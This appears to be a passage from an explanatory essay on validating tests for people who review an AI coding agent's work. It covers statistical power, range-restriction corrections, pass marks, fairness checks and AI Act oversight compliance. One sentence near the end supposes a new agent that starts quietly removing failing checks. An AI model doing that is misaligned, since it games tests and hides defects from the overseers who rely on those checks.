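If the true correlation between test scores and job performance is .30 and the company measures performance perfectly, it needs about 85 people for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. If its performance measure has a reliability of only .60, the expected correlation falls to .23 and it needs about 144 people. With 40 people, an observed correlation of .30 would have a 95% interval from about zero to .56, so the company could hardly tell a useless test from an excellent one. Few companies have 144 people doing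 the same review job. Several could pool their results, but only if their AI agents fail in similar ways.

### The applicants who never got the job

Most employers won't hire people without looking at their scores, and this distorts the results. If the company hires only high scorers, the scores of the people it can study will be close together, and the correlation with performance will look weaker than it would among all applicants. This is *range restriction*. When the company has selected people on the test itself, a standard correction is

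corrected correlation = (u × r) ÷ √[1 + r² × (u² − 1)]

where r is the observed correlation and u is the standard deviation of scores among applicants divided by the standard deviation among the people hired. If these are 10 points and 6 points, u is 1.67, and an observed correlation of .20 becomes .32.

The correction can make the estimate less accurate when the company doesn't know u, the ratio of the reviewers' standard deviation to the applicants'. Suppose the company tests its current reviewers, whom it hired by interview. If it took the better half of interviewees, and interview results correlate .30 with test scores, the reviewers' scores will have a standard deviation of about 9.7 points, against 10 for applicants. The formula then raises an observed correlation of .20 only to .21. A consultant who assumed, from another study, that applicants' standard deviation was 1.67 times the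 reviewers' would report .32.

A dispute over this correction has lowered the accepted figures for nearly every way of choosing staff. In 1998, Schmidt and Hunter summarized how well different methods predict job performance, and employers and researchers have relied on their summary ever since. Sackett, Zhang, Berry and Lievens (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, argued that many such figures were too high. Analysts had taken estimates of range restriction from studies that selected people on the test and applied them to studies of existing employees, where there was probably much less restriction.

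| Method | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | .51 | .42 |
| Job knowledge test | .48 | .40 |
| Work-sample test | .54 | .33 |
| Cognitive ability test | .51 | .31 |
| Unstructured interview | .38 | .19 |

Oh, Le and Roth replied in 2023 that range restriction can be substantial among existing employees too, so omitting the correction makes selection methods look less valid than they are. Sackett and colleagues maintained that analysts should correct only when they have sound evidence of how much restriction occurred. In 2024, Sackett and another group of colleagues analysed studies from recent decades and estimated the validity of cognitive ability tests to be lower still, at .22.

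The dispute matters a good deal for cognitive tests but less for the payments company, because none of these estimates is much above .50. Most of them are also based on supervisors' ratings of overall performance rather than counts of errors caught. The company should ask to see the supporting study if someone offers it a short oversight test with a claimed predictive validity of .70.

### What a correlation of .30 would buy

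A correlation of .30 seems a reasonable hope for a good oversight test, given the figure for work samples. Suppose half of the 100 applicants would be adequate reviewers. If the company hired 20 at random, about 10 would be adequate. If it hired the 20 highest scorers, about 67% of them, or 13 people, would be adequate, assuming scores and performance both follow bell curves. The top fifth average 1.4 standard deviations above the mean on the test, so their performance should average 0.3 × 1.4, or 0.42, standard deviations above the mean.

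That is a worthwhile gain from a few hours of testing. But about seven of the new reviewers would still be inadequate, and 37 of the 80 rejected applicants would have been good enough. A correlation of .10 would raise the adequate share only to 56%, while .42 would raise it to about 74%. The gain also depends on having many more applicants than openings. If the company had to hire 80 of the 100, a test with a correlation of .30 would raise the share only to 54%.

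Comparing the test with random hiring overstates its value, because the company presumably already has some way of choosing people. Suppose it uses a programming exam that correlates .40 with performance. If the oversight test correlates .30 with performance and .60 with the exam, the best combination of the two correlates only .41 with performance, so the new test adds almost nothing. If the two tests correlate only .20 with each other, the combination reaches .46. The oversight test's value to the company therefore depends on whether oversight is mostly domain expertise, which the company can find out by giving both tests to the same people.

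### Where to set the pass mark

The company may prefer a minimum score to a ranking. Peh and colleagues describe the usual procedure, the Angoff method, in which judges estimate the probability that a borderline candidate, someone who is only just competent, would get each item right. The pass mark is the sum of the average estimates for each item. If the test has 20 defects and the judges' estimates average .65, the pass mark is 13.

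Judges of an oversight test know where the defects are, which makes the defects seem easier to catch. A missing line, for example, looks obvious to anyone who has just read that it is missing. The judges should therefore take the test before they see the answers, then compare their estimates of how often reviewers would catch each defect with how often real reviewers did. They also need to set a limit on false alarms.

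However carefully the judges work, luck will decide many results near the passing score. On this test, someone who catches 55% of defects in the long run has a 25% chance of passing, and someone who catches 75% has a 10% chance of failing. The company could let people who narrowly fail take a second version, but more weak reviewers would then pass too.

A pass mark based on norms avoids the judges' problem, but it shows only how an applicant compares with other people, not whether the applicant knows enough. The short form of the AICOS knowledge test, for example, has a low cut point of 4 out of 12 and a high one of 11, which correspond to about the bottom and top 15% of German-speaking adults. Verí concludes that the evidence behind existing measures does not validate any cut-off for the workplace.

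### Can strength in one area make up for weakness in another?

Suppose the test contains 40 defects, ten each of wrong calculations, missing steps, security holes and excessive permissions. To pass, a candidate might have to catch at least 28 in total (a *compensatory* rule) or at least seven of each kind (a *non-compensatory* rule). In the long run, Kofi catches 80% of every kind, while Lena catches only 20% of security holes but 95% of the other three kinds.

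| Rule | Kofi passes | Lena passes |
|---|---|---|
| At least 28 of 40 in total | 96% | 96% |
| At least 7 of 10 of each kind | 60% | Under 0.1% |
| At least 28 in total and 5 of each kind | 94% | 3% |

The compensatory rule doesn't distinguish Lena from Kofi, although Lena would let most security holes into the payment system. The strict non-compensatory rule rejects Lena but also rejects Kofi four times in ten, because he has to pass four short tests. Combining a required total with lower minimums on each test works much better here. The company would choose differently if two people reviewed every change, since a colleague who is good at security could catch the holes Lena missed.

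Some failures may justify a stricter rule, under which high marks elsewhere can't make up for them. Peh and colleagues cite data from one medical school, where many candidates with high overall marks had missed actions essential to patient safety. They note that in some licensing examinations, candidates who make a critical error fail regardless of their other marks. In their own design, a serious failure caps the grade instead of deducting marks. For a code reviewer, approving a change that exposes customers' card numbers might count as a serious failure. The company should decide which failures count before anyone takes the test, and keep the list short, because even a careful person can make one serious mistake. Verí also proposes non-compensatory rules for workplace tests of AI use, but as a design that still needs validation.

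### Do equally good reviewers get equal scores?

Under the Guidelines, agencies will generally treat a group's pass rate as a sign of adverse impact if it is less than four fifths of the highest group's. Whether a test meets this rule of thumb depends on how selective the employer is. Suppose two groups' average scores differ by half a standard deviation. If the employer passes 80% of the higher-scoring group, it will pass about 63% of the other, a ratio of .79. If it passes only 20% of the higher-scoring group, it will pass 9% of the other, a ratio of .45.

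Pass rates on their own don't show whether a test is fair to different groups. Testers also look for *differential item functioning*, where people of equal ability but from different groups have different chances of success on an item. Peh and colleagues suggest comparing groups by language background, field of work and earlier access to AI tools.

Suppose 60 of 100 native English speakers catch a certain defect, but only 45 of 100 other applicants with the same total score do. The odds are 60/40 and 45/55, so the first group's odds are 1.8 times as high. By a common convention in the testing industry, that is a moderate difference, and the company should look at the item. Perhaps the only clue to the defect was an idiom in the agent's summary. If reviewers have to read such summaries every day, the item may be fair. But if the agent could just as easily write plainer English, the company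 should change both the agent's instructions and the item.

This method matches people on their total test score, so it can't detect a disadvantage that affects every item equally. If the whole test uses a review tool that one group has had less chance to practise with, that group will score lower, but no single item will stand out. The company would need evidence from outside the test, such as whether the test underestimates how many planted defects that group later catches at work.

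### How long does the evidence last?

The Guidelines set no expiry date for a validation study, but they tell employers to consider changes in the job and its applicants. For most jobs such changes take years, but the payments company may replace its coding agent several times a year.

The company can't run a new validation study each time the agent changes. Even with 100 reviewers, a fall in the correlation from .30 to .15 would be well within chance. It can more realistically check the parts of the argument that a new agent is most likely to invalidate. It can compare a sample of the new agent's natural defects with the kinds in the job analysis, and replace test items that no longer resemble the agent's defects. If the new agent makes the same kinds of mistake less often, the old evidence probably still supports the test. If it stops making arithmetic errors and starts quietly removing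 failing checks, the company needs a new job analysis and probably a new study.

### Different uses need different evidence

The company might use the same test for something other than hiring, and the evidence it needs for each use depends mostly on the consequences of a wrong score.

| Use | What a wrong score does | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Blurs a comparison between groups | A sound answer key and enough participants |
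| Training feedback | Leads to a needless lesson or a missed one | A separate score for each kind of defect, and signs that practice helps |
| Hiring | Costs a good applicant a job or lets a weak reviewer in | Job analysis, content- or criterion-based evidence, a defensible pass mark and checks for unfairness |
| Certification | Misleads every employer who trusts the certificate | All of that for many workplaces and AI systems, plus secure test versions and an expiry date |

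A researcher comparing average results on two review screens can use a test that is far too unreliable to rank individuals. Some error is also acceptable in training feedback, as long as trainers can correct it in the next session. But a company that collects scores for training and later uses them to decide whom to dismiss lacks the evidence to justify that higher-stakes use.

Certification is the most demanding use because the certifier doesn't know where people will work. The payments company can defend its test by showing that the items come from its own software. A body that certifies people to oversee AI in general would have to show that someone who finds defects in payment software will also find them elsewhere, and nobody has shown that. A certificate for reviewing one kind of code, valid for a year, would be much easier to support.

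### Testing whether oversight complies with the law

European employers may need different evidence, because the AI Act requires competent oversight of high-risk systems but doesn't specify a test for it. Langer and colleagues describe a choice between cheap checklists, which may certify oversight that doesn't work, and costly experiments that measure how well overseers catch errors.

Making the checklist longer doesn't solve the problem. Langer and colleagues note that requirements could be added endlessly and at any level of detail, such as particular skills for overseers or a maximum shift length. Without concrete standards, firms could pass off almost any arrangement as compliant and argue afterwards that it had been the best available. Standards bodies are working on the question. In the meantime, the uncertainty may be hardest on small firms that can't afford a compliance department.

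Langer and colleagues suggest combining the methods, for example by running an experiment when a checklist gives an unclear result. But a bad checklist can also give a clear result, and if every firm ticks every box, nobody runs an experiment. It would be safer to test a random sample of firms whatever their checklists show, and to test more often where mistakes do more harm.

These experiments could be much smaller than the ones needed for hiring, since a regulator mainly needs to know whether a firm's oversight works, not which overseer is best. Suppose a firm has 20 overseers who catch 80% of errors on average, and it plants ten different errors in each person's work. One person's result has a standard error of about 13 points, which is too imprecise for deciding whom to promote. The team's result, based on 200 errors, has a standard error of about 3 points, which is accurate enough to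 show whether the team meets a standard of, say, 70%. A lawmaker or a standards body would first have to set that standard.
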